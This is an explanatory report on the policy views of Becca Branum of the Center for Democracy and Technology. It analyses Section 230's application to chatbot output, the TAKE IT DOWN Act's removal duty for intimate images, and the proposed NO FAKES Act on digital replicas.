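# Becca Branum on AI Legislation and Free Expression

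## Becca Branum's role and the law behind the debates

Becca Branum is an American lawyer who works on free speech and technology policy. At the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, she is second in charge of the Free Expression Project, with the title of deputy director, and comments on US bills and laws about AI-generated content. These bills and laws cover sexual deepfakes (the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025), computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance (the proposed NO FAKES Act), deceptive AI media in elections, and chatbots that children use. Critics of such laws often share their aims but object that a law broad enough to cover the abuse may also cover satire or news reporting. The argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, and Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services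 from most liability for content that others provide.

Branum studied at Boston University and the University of Minnesota Law School. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Becca Branum*, she began her career at the University of Minnesota's Consortium on Law and Values in Health, Environment & the Life Sciences, where she worked on the legal and ethical implications of emerging technologies. She has also been a law clerk for the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law and a senior counsel in the Senate. She left the Senate for CDT in 2024. Stand Together Trust's *Becca Branum*, a speaker page for an event that year, already lists her present title.

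The MacArthur Foundation, which describes CDT as working for policies that "keep the Internet open and innovative", has funded it repeatedly. Its grants included $650,000 for a digital copyright project in 2007 and $400,000 for one on internet architecture in 2013. Technology companies supply a minority of CDT's funding. Section 230 saves those companies a good deal of money, and some of the bills that CDT opposes would cost them some. This is a reason to check CDT's arguments against sources with no financial ties to those companies, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

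CDT's Free Expression Project promotes laws and policies that support internet users' right to speak, in the United States and abroad. An earlier deputy director's job included work on the First Amendment, Section 230 and content moderation, according to FOSI's profile *Caitlin Vogus*. Kate Ruane, who has worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and PEN America, directs the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Ruane*.

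Because Branum works for an organisation, it can be hard to tell which opinions are her own. An article under her name is the best evidence, though she is unlikely to dissent openly from her employer on its own website. Remarks to a reporter or on a panel are also hers, but they are short, and somebody else picks the question. In June 2026, for example, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a discussion called "How to Protect Kids From Chatbots Without Bans", which ITIF's *Becca Branum* lists among her events. Speakers do not necessarily share the position in an event's title. A coalition letter is much weaker evidence, because it contains what every signatory could accept, CDT signs it as an organisation, and Branum may not have helped write it. The same caution applies to CDT's briefs and reports unless they name her.

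### Content-based laws and strict scrutiny

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and judges are most suspicious of content-based laws, which apply to speech because of what it says. Most of these laws must pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The law was content-based because whether a shop had broken it depended on what the game depicted. Whatever the games' merit, California could not prove that they harmed children. The state had also left other violent entertainment alone, including cartoons, and the industry's own ratings already kept many violent games out of children's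 hands.

Several kinds of speech that matter for AI fall outside this protection. A scammer who clones a relative's voice to get money is committing fraud and has no First Amendment defence. Defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, is also unprotected, although the person suing must prove some degree of fault. Obscenity covers only sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sex in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value, so plenty of sexual imagery is not obscene. Sexual images of real children are unprotected whether or not they are obscene.

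Falsehood alone does not remove speech from First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about having received military medals. A deepfake bill that covers only fraud, defamation and obscenity is fairly safe in court but adds little to existing law, while one that also covers fakes that merely mislead or offend will probably have to pass strict scrutiny.

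### How Section 230 works

In 1995, a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, was a publisher answerable for what its users posted because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have faced less legal risk. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this penalty for moderating.

A court applying the law's main provision first asks whether the defendant is a provider or user of an "interactive computer service". Social networks, search engines and web hosts all qualify, and so does a person who forwards someone else's message.

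The next question is whether the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content. In *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Holmes names *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) as an influential case on this point. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, complained to America Online and later sued it for acting too slowly. The appeals court ruled against him, holding that deciding whether to publish or withdraw a post is a publisher's work and that Section 230 protects the company even after a complaint. Critics of Section 230 rightly point out that a company can therefore know about a harmful post, leave it up and owe the victim nothing.

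Last, the court asks whether someone else provided the content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be providers of the same post. Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 housing discrimination case involving Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) found that the site had done so by requiring users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site remained protected for what users wrote in an open comments box.

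A separate provision protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

The shield does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so the Justice Department can charge a website no matter who wrote the content. It also does not affect intellectual property law, which is why copyright has its own notice-and-takedown system, in which a service must remove content after receiving a complaint. Appeals courts disagree on whether "intellectual property" includes state-law rights, such as a celebrity's right to control the commercial use of their name and face. The NO FAKES Act would be classed as an intellectual property law, which would settle the question for claims under the act. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, but there is no general exception for state criminal law.

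CDT defends this arrangement. In October 2025 it hosted a conference with Stand Together Trust, a philanthropic organisation, that included a session titled "Section 230's Free Expression Firewall". According to the programme Stand Together published, without the law platforms would be unlikely to risk hosting content "with even a whiff of controversy". A service earns almost nothing from any single post but could face an expensive lawsuit over it, so removing the post is cheaper even when the post is lawful. CDT often raises this concern, known as over-removal, in its work.

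Much of Section 230's value to a defendant lies in getting a case dismissed early. On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company that loses its Section 230 argument in the trial court cannot appeal immediately. The panel reasoned that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, a long-standing defender of the law whose article appears in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, objected that early dismissal was the whole point of it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, made the same complaint for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The ruling is narrower than these objections suggest, because trial judges can still dismiss a case early. But a service that fails to persuade the trial judge may now face years of litigation before an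 appeals court considers the question.

### Whether a chatbot's output is the company's own content

The last step is hard to apply to chatbots. A user types a prompt, and a model that a company trained on other people's writing produces an answer. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* explains that authorship is hard to assign because the output depends on both the wording of the prompt and the training data, and because the model sometimes produces a false statement with no direct source in either.

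Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that if ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the remark but raises the possibility that, because developers cannot predict every response, the chatbot is itself the "other" content provider and its maker is not liable. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, has pointed out that a libelled person would then have no recourse "against anyone", because nobody can sue a chatbot. This seems a strong reason to reject the theory, since Congress shielded the host of a libel on the understanding that its author remained answerable.

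Companies might argue that a chatbot only remixes what others have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this defense should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false claim had never existed in any form before the chatbot produced it. The defense is stronger when the chatbot is repeating other people's words. According to Sherman's *Future of Speech Online*, Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, said at the conference CDT co-hosted that there is an argument for protection if a user asks for a paragraph from five named websites and the chatbot merely copies the text. In her view, a completely new answer probably gets no protection. EFF (2026) likewise describes a spectrum from harmful content that the user generated to content to which the company materially contributed.

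Courts have decided only parts of this question. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a federal trial court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024) that a website keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. The more important rulings came on 24 March 2026, when one judge of the same court decided two cases against Meta over Facebook advertisements for stock scams. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. The judge found that Section 230 covered amplification and dismissed the case. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped the advertiser create and refine the advertisements, and the judge denied Meta Section 230 protection. The plaintiffs still lost, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on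 Eric Goldman's blog.

*Bouck* is weak authority. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, and that the decision binds no other court. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, also at Katten, think the decision is wrong. They argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser has an unlawful purpose, and its output depends on what the user puts in. That argument is reasonable when an advertiser supplies the pitch and approves the final text, but much less convincing when a chatbot accuses a stranger of a crime without being asked to.

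*Walters v. OpenAI* involved such an accusation, after ChatGPT falsely connected a radio host, Mark Walters, with embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without reaching Section 230, which the company had never invoked. According to Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, the court found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's disclaimers, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that a company able to win on ordinary defamation law has no reason to risk a bad precedent on Section 230. Plaintiffs avoid the statute too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot sued over a defective product, which avoids treating the company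 as a publisher. Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output is a separate question. Because both sides avoid Section 230, and quick appeals are now unavailable in the Ninth Circuit, the courts may not settle how it applies for some time.

Germany has no Section 230, but a court there has faced the same factual question. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams, making connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Glyn Moody reports in Techdirt's *liability* archive that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction in 2026 because it considered the summaries Google's own content.

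Congress could settle the matter by statute. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have ended Section 230 immunity in civil claims where the underlying conduct involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. Nolan (2025) describes the episode in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*. The bill lapsed with that Congress. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal product liability law.

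CDT signed a letter against the 2023 bill with the ACLU, EFF, Americans for Prosperity and others, according to TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk*. The signatories objected mainly to the bill's breadth. In the text that the R Street Institute published, they wrote that because services now use AI to recommend and moderate posts, the bill would make almost any website liable for virtually everything its users posted. That assumes a very broad reading of "involved", but the concern is real. At a February 2026 debate covered in Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026), law professor Jess Miers similarly argued that a blanket rule against AI could reach the ordinary ranking and editing of other people's content.

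The letter's signatories asked Congress not to cut short the debate over whether Section 230 covers chatbots. They did not claim that it does, and they acknowledged that even the law's supporters disagree. By signing, CDT opposed a blanket exclusion without endorsing blanket immunity. Branum had not yet joined CDT at the time, so the letter is not evidence of her own view.

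## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the removal of intimate images

Branum was at CDT when Congress debated the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and she has written and spoken about it under her own name. The act covers nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning real or AI-generated sexual images of a person shared without consent. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. It created a federal crime, effective immediately, and a duty on online services to remove reported images, effective a year later. Most of the controversy concerns the removal duty.

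### The crime

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. For a real image, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy when the image was made or obtained. For a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real image, they must show that the person did not consent to its publication. The crime does not cover images that are a matter of public concern or that show what the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually.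 Threatening to publish is also a crime.

Most states already had laws of this kind. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, is president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse. She said on a Lawfare podcast with Branum (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies*, 2025) that three states had such laws in 2013 and 49 had them by 2025. Franks wanted a federal crime because it would give the whole country one definition and a stronger deterrent, but she found a serious flaw in the act's text. The act exempts a person who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself", presumably to protect people who post their own nude selfies. Read literally, it could also exempt a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner.

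### How the removal duty works

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. The law exempts email providers, broadband providers, and sites that mostly publish material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper site with a comments section.

The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request. The request must give contact details, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, and briefly state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.

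The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a platform that fails to "reasonably comply". The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. A platform that removes an image in good faith because its publication appears unlawful is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

### How lawful images could come down

On 12 February 2025, the day before the Senate vote, CDT and eleven other organisations, including the Authors Guild and EFF, wrote to senators. They called the nonconsensual sharing of intimate images "profoundly harmful" and asked the Senate to amend the bill. CDT's *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) does not name Branum.

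Their main objection was that the removal duty covers more than the crime does, because the exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern appear only in the criminal part. This is correct, though the two missing exceptions have different effects. Suppose a woman protests topless in a public square and a bystander posts a photograph. Posting it is probably not a crime, because she exposed herself voluntarily in public. Yet she can truthfully tell the platform that she never agreed to publication, and nothing in the removal part lets the platform refuse on the ground that the picture is newsworthy. A pornographic performer who agreed to publication cannot honestly say the same, so the danger to lawful pornography comes mainly from false or mistaken complaints.

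A performer might post a nude photograph of herself on a social network that allows nudity. A former partner who wants to reduce her income could then fill in the removal form, pretending to act on her behalf and stating that she never consented. The form would be complete, and the platform could not tell from the photograph whether she had consented. To find out, it would have to contact her, confirm that she is the person in the picture and get an answer within two days.

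If the platform removes the photograph over a false complaint, it loses almost nothing, because one post earns very little and the act shields good-faith removals, but if it keeps the photograph and the complaint was true, it risks the penalty. Even if the post were worth a dollar to the platform, a generous estimate, removing it would be cheaper whenever the chance of a full penalty exceeded about 1 in 53,000. The chance for any single post is small, because the FTC would have to learn of the failure and decide to pursue it, and a platform that had investigated carefully could argue that it had complied reasonably. But even a small chance can make removal without investigation the sensible business decision. The platform may then also remove identical copies from the performer's other posts. The act gives her no right to an explanation, an appeal or the return of her photograph, although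 the platform may have its own appeals process.

Copyright law gives people who post material more protection than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. A copyright complainant must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can face a claim for damages. The person who posted the material can also send a counter-notice, after which the service generally restores it unless the complainant goes to court. The act has no equivalent safeguards, as CDT and its co-signatories pointed out.

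They also complained that people routinely abuse the copyright system despite its safeguards, so importing those safeguards might help less than hoped. Doing so would also burden victims. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, helped set up content moderation at Facebook. In the discussion with DiResta and colleagues, he said that platforms have to weigh such requirements against the need to make reporting easy for people in distress. Counter-notices would be especially risky here, because an abuser could use one to put an image back online while the victim looked for a lawyer. A penalty for knowingly false complaints seems easier to defend, since it would place little burden on honest victims.

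The signatories' third concern was that the deadline would push platforms towards automated filters, which often remove lawful speech. The seriousness of this risk depends on the filter. Software that guesses whether an image is sexual or consensual will make many mistakes. Hashing is far more reliable, but it only finds identical copies of known images. The software computes a digital fingerprint of a reported image and looks for matches. If the image was wrongly flagged, its copies will be wrongly flagged as well. The FTC encourages platforms to share the hashes of adults' images through StopNCII.org so that other services can block them. The performer's photograph could therefore disappear from several sites after one false complaint.

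### Private messages and encryption

The signatories also objected that the bill exempted email but not direct messages or cloud storage. The problem is most acute with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the provider cannot find and delete an image in it. The signatories feared that the bill would either require providers to remove images they cannot see or push them to scan content in ways that break encryption.

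In April 2025, CDT signed a second letter on this point, which also does not name Branum. In the Internet Society's *Fix the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Protect Encryption* (2025), civil society groups and security experts told the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the bill was "an existential threat to encryption". They noted that the bill did not specify what "reasonable efforts" to find copies would involve. They also asked the House to extend the email exemption to private messaging, private storage and other encrypted services, but Congress did not change the bill's text.

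The act may not require anyone to break encryption. It applies to images "published" on a platform, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court might decide that sending a picture to one person is not publishing it. A platform also need only comply reasonably and remove copies it knows about. "Existential threat" therefore seems too strong, but the concern remains. The definition of a covered platform expressly mentions messages, and at least one federal court, interpreting another part of the same communications statute, has treated direct messages on Twitter as published. The FTC's guidance lists messaging services as covered but does not explain what a provider should do if it cannot read its users' messages. An exemption limited to private, encrypted messages would have removed the uncertainty, but it would also have left victims without a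 removal right when images circulate in large private groups.

### Branum and Franks on the removal duty

Branum gave her own views in the Lawfare discussion, recorded before Trump signed the bill. None of the guests supported the removal duty, so she began by making the case for it herself. She said that letting people demand the removal of their own images was "extraordinarily powerful", and that she had personally wanted CDT to be able to support the provision. Platforms often responded late or gave little account of what they removed. She was concerned about the lawful material that might be removed along with nonconsensual images, but had no concern about the removal of those images themselves.

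Like CDT, she attributed over-removal to economic incentives, since a service with a short deadline and few moderators will delete a picture rather than risk FTC enforcement. She added that the act does not require platforms to check whether a reported picture contains nudity. A platform may leave up an unflattering photograph of a clothed person, but the act does not penalise it for taking the photograph down.

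Branum also wondered whether technology companies had backed this bill because it would be cheaper to implement than the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required them to redesign their services. Several large platforms supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so CDT's funding from technology companies is a poor explanation for its objections to the bill.

Franks was harsher, even though her organisation represents victims. She welcomed the act's criminal provision but called the removal duty a "poison pill". She argued that bad-faith complaints might bury genuine ones and that victims would receive a promise platforms could not keep. She would have dropped the duty and pursued broader reform of Section 230. Branum, who called the bill "a bit of a heartbreaker", thought Congress could have written a constitutional removal system that also protected privacy. She said she wanted to help the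 FTC and the courts interpret the act with those aims.

They also discussed whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. Franks thought Congress had accidentally left them out, because the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", a term borrowed from a 2022 law about real images. The Congressional Research Service considers both readings possible. The better reading is that the duty covers deepfakes, since the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC has adopted this reading.

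Branum's longer-term worry was that Congress would copy the model for content that is harder to identify and whose removal is less clearly justified. This was plausible, since the proposed NO FAKES Act contains a takedown duty for digital replicas.

### What Branum asked platforms to do

Three months after the signing, Branum (2025) argued in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that the act's ambiguity lets a platform choose between doing the minimum needed to avoid FTC enforcement and building a process that works for victims. She asked for plain-language policies that expressly prohibit nonconsensual intimate images, both real and AI-generated. She said victims should be able to report an image without opening an account, because creating one delays removal and, where a site uses age verification, may force them to hand over sensitive personal information. They also should not have to look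 at or interact with the image to report it, though a report button beside the content is good practice. After a report, the platform should direct them to helplines and legal aid.

The article also recommends that platforms preserve lawful and consensual content and be more transparent about how they respond to complaints. Branum argued that this would also serve victims, because abusive requests would undermine trust in the system. She did not explain how a platform should tell a false complaint from a true one within 48 hours, which is the hardest part of the problem.

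Her evidence came from a CDT report, apparently *Rapid Response*, which she wrote with her colleague Mi Yeon Kim through a working group of several organisations. The National Network to End Domestic Violence co-chairs the group. According to Branum's summary, platforms' reporting processes can be opaque, inconsistent and hard to use. Platforms often bury their rules in long documents written for legal compliance, and some accept reports only from account holders.

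Independent research supports this. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims, found reporting processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective", though the sample is too small to show how common such experiences are. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day and none of the others in more than three weeks. This was a small test of one platform, before the act existed, but it suggests that platforms remove images much faster when the law gives them a reason to. That is a good argument for a legal duty, and a reason to doubt that appeals to companies' sense of responsibility, like much of Branum's article, will achieve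 much alone.

The FTC's later guidance includes much of what Branum wanted for victims. The FTC urges platforms to accept reports from people without accounts, allow reporting directly from the image, give each request a tracking number and tell the person who complained what happened. The guidance includes little of what she wanted for lawful speech. The FTC does not suggest notifying the user whose post was removed, offering that user an appeal or publishing statistics.

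### The constitutional case for the act

In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a memorandum to House members, former Justice Department official Bond (2025) defended the bill as a constitutional and targeted response to a growing problem. Gandhi and Billen (2025) welcomed the Senate vote on behalf of Encode, an AI advocacy group, in *The US Senate's Passage of the TAKE IT DOWN ACT is Progress*.

Their case for the criminal provision is strong. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld similar state laws, most of them under strict scrutiny. Like those laws, the federal provision requires a guilty state of mind, protects identifiable people and excludes matters of public concern. Deepfakes raise a slightly different question, because a fake does not disclose anything private. But the act covers only fakes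 that a viewer could mistake for real images, which excludes cartoons and most obvious satire.

Those precedents are much less helpful on the removal duty, which is the main way the federal act differs from the state laws. The best argument for the duty is that prosecution comes too late, because copies spread within hours. As Conner noted, many victims also do not want a court case and just want the image gone. The duty begins only when somebody reports a particular image, so platforms do not have to monitor everything their users post.

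These points establish a compelling interest, but under strict scrutiny a court must also consider whether a narrower law would have worked. On this question CDT and its co-signatories have the better argument, because Congress could have copied the exceptions from the criminal part into the removal part with little harm to most victims. Greeno (2025), in a University of North Carolina law journal, reached a similar view, calling the act "a monumental step" but proposing a few simple changes to help it survive a challenge.

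### Enforcement since May 2026

Federal authorities are already enforcing the act's criminal provisions. The first conviction came on 9 April 2026, after an Ohio man pleaded guilty to using AI to make and distribute intimate images of people including minors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Authorities have also seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the act, celebrates both events in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. Neither event tests CDT's objections, which concern the removal duty.

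The FTC (2026) began enforcing that duty on 19 May. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok, X and Discord, to remind them of the deadline. The agency then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appeared to have no removal process and could face the same penalties. The legal theory is not straightforward, because a tool that makes a picture for one customer is not obviously a forum for users' content. The FTC may therefore have to show that the company regularly publishes or hosts such images.

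The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the act or published complaint totals by early December 2026. In September, it was still telling victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours.

Even if the FTC publishes its figures, they will be of little use for measuring over-removal. Its complaint site accepts reports that a platform failed to remove an image or has no removal process, but it has no category for people whose lawful posts were removed. The act does not require platforms to publish data on those removals either. CDT's prediction could therefore be right without showing up in the official numbers. The transparency that Branum asked for in 2025 would be the obvious way to check it.

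Critics also fear selective enforcement. Feiner's Verge article, *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, raised the possibility that the act would help government censors more than victims. Franks had warned that an FTC close to the president might spare his allies and pursue companies he dislikes. The FTC sent its reminder letters to X as well as its competitors, which is mildly reassuring, but a reminder carries no penalty. The FTC's first choice of defendant will be better evidence of whether it enforces the act selectively.

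Franks had expected and hoped that technology groups would ask a court to block the removal duty soon after the signing, but no such case appears to have followed. In the most prominent lawsuit in the area, filed in July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a different law, Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, considers the Minnesota law far too broad, but a ruling on a ban on tools would settle little about a duty to remove images.

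The removal duty may get its first test when the FTC sues a platform that contests the case. The platform could invoke Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts that the 2018 sex trafficking law expressly amended Section 230. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, however, does not address how it fits with that statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the FTC might respond that the act implicitly repeals Section 230 for violations of the removal duty. A court might well accept this argument, since the duty would otherwise have little force against the platforms Congress wrote it for. If a court did strike down the duty, the act's criminal prohibition would survive, because the act provides that invalidating one part does not affect the rest.

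## The NO FAKES Act and state laws on election deepfakes

The NO FAKES Act would extend notice and takedown from sexual images to almost any realistic computer-generated copy of a real person. CDT has signed three coalition letters against it, in September 2024, July 2025 and June 2026. The first two do not name Branum. Her worry that Congress would copy the TAKE IT DOWN Act's model is consistent with the letters, but she was not commenting on this bill.

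Senators Marsha Blackburn, Chris Coons, Thom Tillis and Amy Klobuchar introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026, with a House companion, H.R. 8915. It is the fourth version in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that some senators still doubted that it protected "legitimate first amendment speech". On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

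### What the bill would do

The committee-approved text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It must show the person in something they did not perform or appear in, or materially change the character of something they did.

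People could not sell this right while alive, but they could license it for up to ten years at a time through a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a child could last five years at most and would need a court's approval. After a person's death, the heirs would hold the right for ten years and could then renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years after the death, by showing recent authorised use of the voice or likeness. The committee made renewal easy by counting an old film or song that is still on the market as use. Most successful performers' estates could probably keep the right for the full 70 years.

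Anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable if they know that it is one or deliberately avoid finding out. Making a replica but keeping it private would not break the law. Companies would also be liable for offering tools designed or marketed mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that this would cover an app that animates old photographs without the consent of everyone in them. That seems unlikely, since such an app is not built to copy anyone in particular.

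The bill exempts replicas in genuine news, documentaries and biographical works, but a documentary loses its exemption if the replica creates the false impression that the footage is authentic. Replicas in "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody are also exempt if the use is consistent with the public interest. So are fleeting uses and advertisements for any of these works. None of the exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas, and labelling a replica as AI-generated is not a defence.

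A platform that hosts users' posts would become liable for a replica only after it receives a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. It could escape liability by removing the replica as soon as is technically and practically feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint. The person who posted the replica could send a counter-notice, after which the platform would be allowed to restore it.

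An individual who breaks the law would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online service at least $25,000. A platform would owe at least $25,000 per work if it had made a good-faith effort to meet its obligations. Otherwise it would owe $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A plaintiff who proved greater losses could recover those instead, along with the defendant's profits.

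Platforms would face these damages because the bill's text classifies it as an intellectual property law, which puts it outside Section 230's liability shield. Most of the takedown system depends on that classification, because without it a platform that knowingly left up a fake would usually owe the victim nothing, as in *Zeran*.

### A satirical video of a governor

Suppose a comedian posts a realistic video, labelled as AI-generated, of a governor who has cut spending on flood defences. In the video, the governor sits in a rowing boat on a flooded high street and congratulates herself on the savings.

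The video is a digital replica because it is realistic, the governor is recognisable and she never got into the boat. The definition has no exclusion for satire, so the comedian has to rely on the exceptions. A court would probably find that the video qualifies. But the governor could argue that it is not bona fide satire because some viewers believed it, or that misleading voters is not in the public interest. Senator Peter Welch reasoned similarly during the committee's debate, when, according to the Cato Institute, he said the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint because it "was not satire".

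The governor's office then states in a notice to the platform that it believes in good faith that the video is unauthorised and no exception applies. The office could owe $25,000 if it never considered the exceptions, but it would owe nothing if it considered them and honestly reached the wrong answer.

Removing the video would be much safer for the platform than keeping it up and defending it as satire. If a court rejected that defense, the platform would owe at least $25,000, and it might have to argue that refusing a valid notice was consistent with a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. If it lost that argument too, 150 displays would be enough to reach the $750,000 maximum. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that something was not a digital replica, but this video is plainly a replica, and the dispute is about whether it is satire.

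To get the video back, the comedian must sign a counter-notice in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may still refuse to restore the video. If it agrees, it must send the governor a copy of the counter-notice, including the comedian's address, and wait at least 14 days. A video removed two weeks before an election could not return before election day. If the governor sues, the platform must take the video down again.

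If the comedian posted anonymously, the governor could also obtain a subpoena for the comedian's identity from a court clerk, using the takedown notice and a sworn statement of purpose. No judge would first have to consider whether the claim had any merit.

### How the bill answers CDT's letters

CDT (2024) and nine other groups, including library associations and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote to the bill's sponsors in September 2024. They complained that a user could challenge a removal only by suing in federal court within 14 days. The counter-notice procedure only weakly addresses this, because a user who completes it has no right to restoration. The signatories also objected to a duty to remove "all instances" of a replica and to damages of up to $1 million. The current bill limits the search to fingerprint matches uploaded after the notice and caps fixed damages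 at $750,000. Fingerprint matching still cannot distinguish a clip reposted for criticism from other reposts of the same clip.

Their warning that people could sign away the rights to their own faces has had less effect. A "reasonably specific" description of future uses could still appear in terms of service that few people read. The committee did add a rule that creditors cannot take the right from a living person, for example in bankruptcy. But it moved away from CDT's position on rights after death by making them easier to renew.

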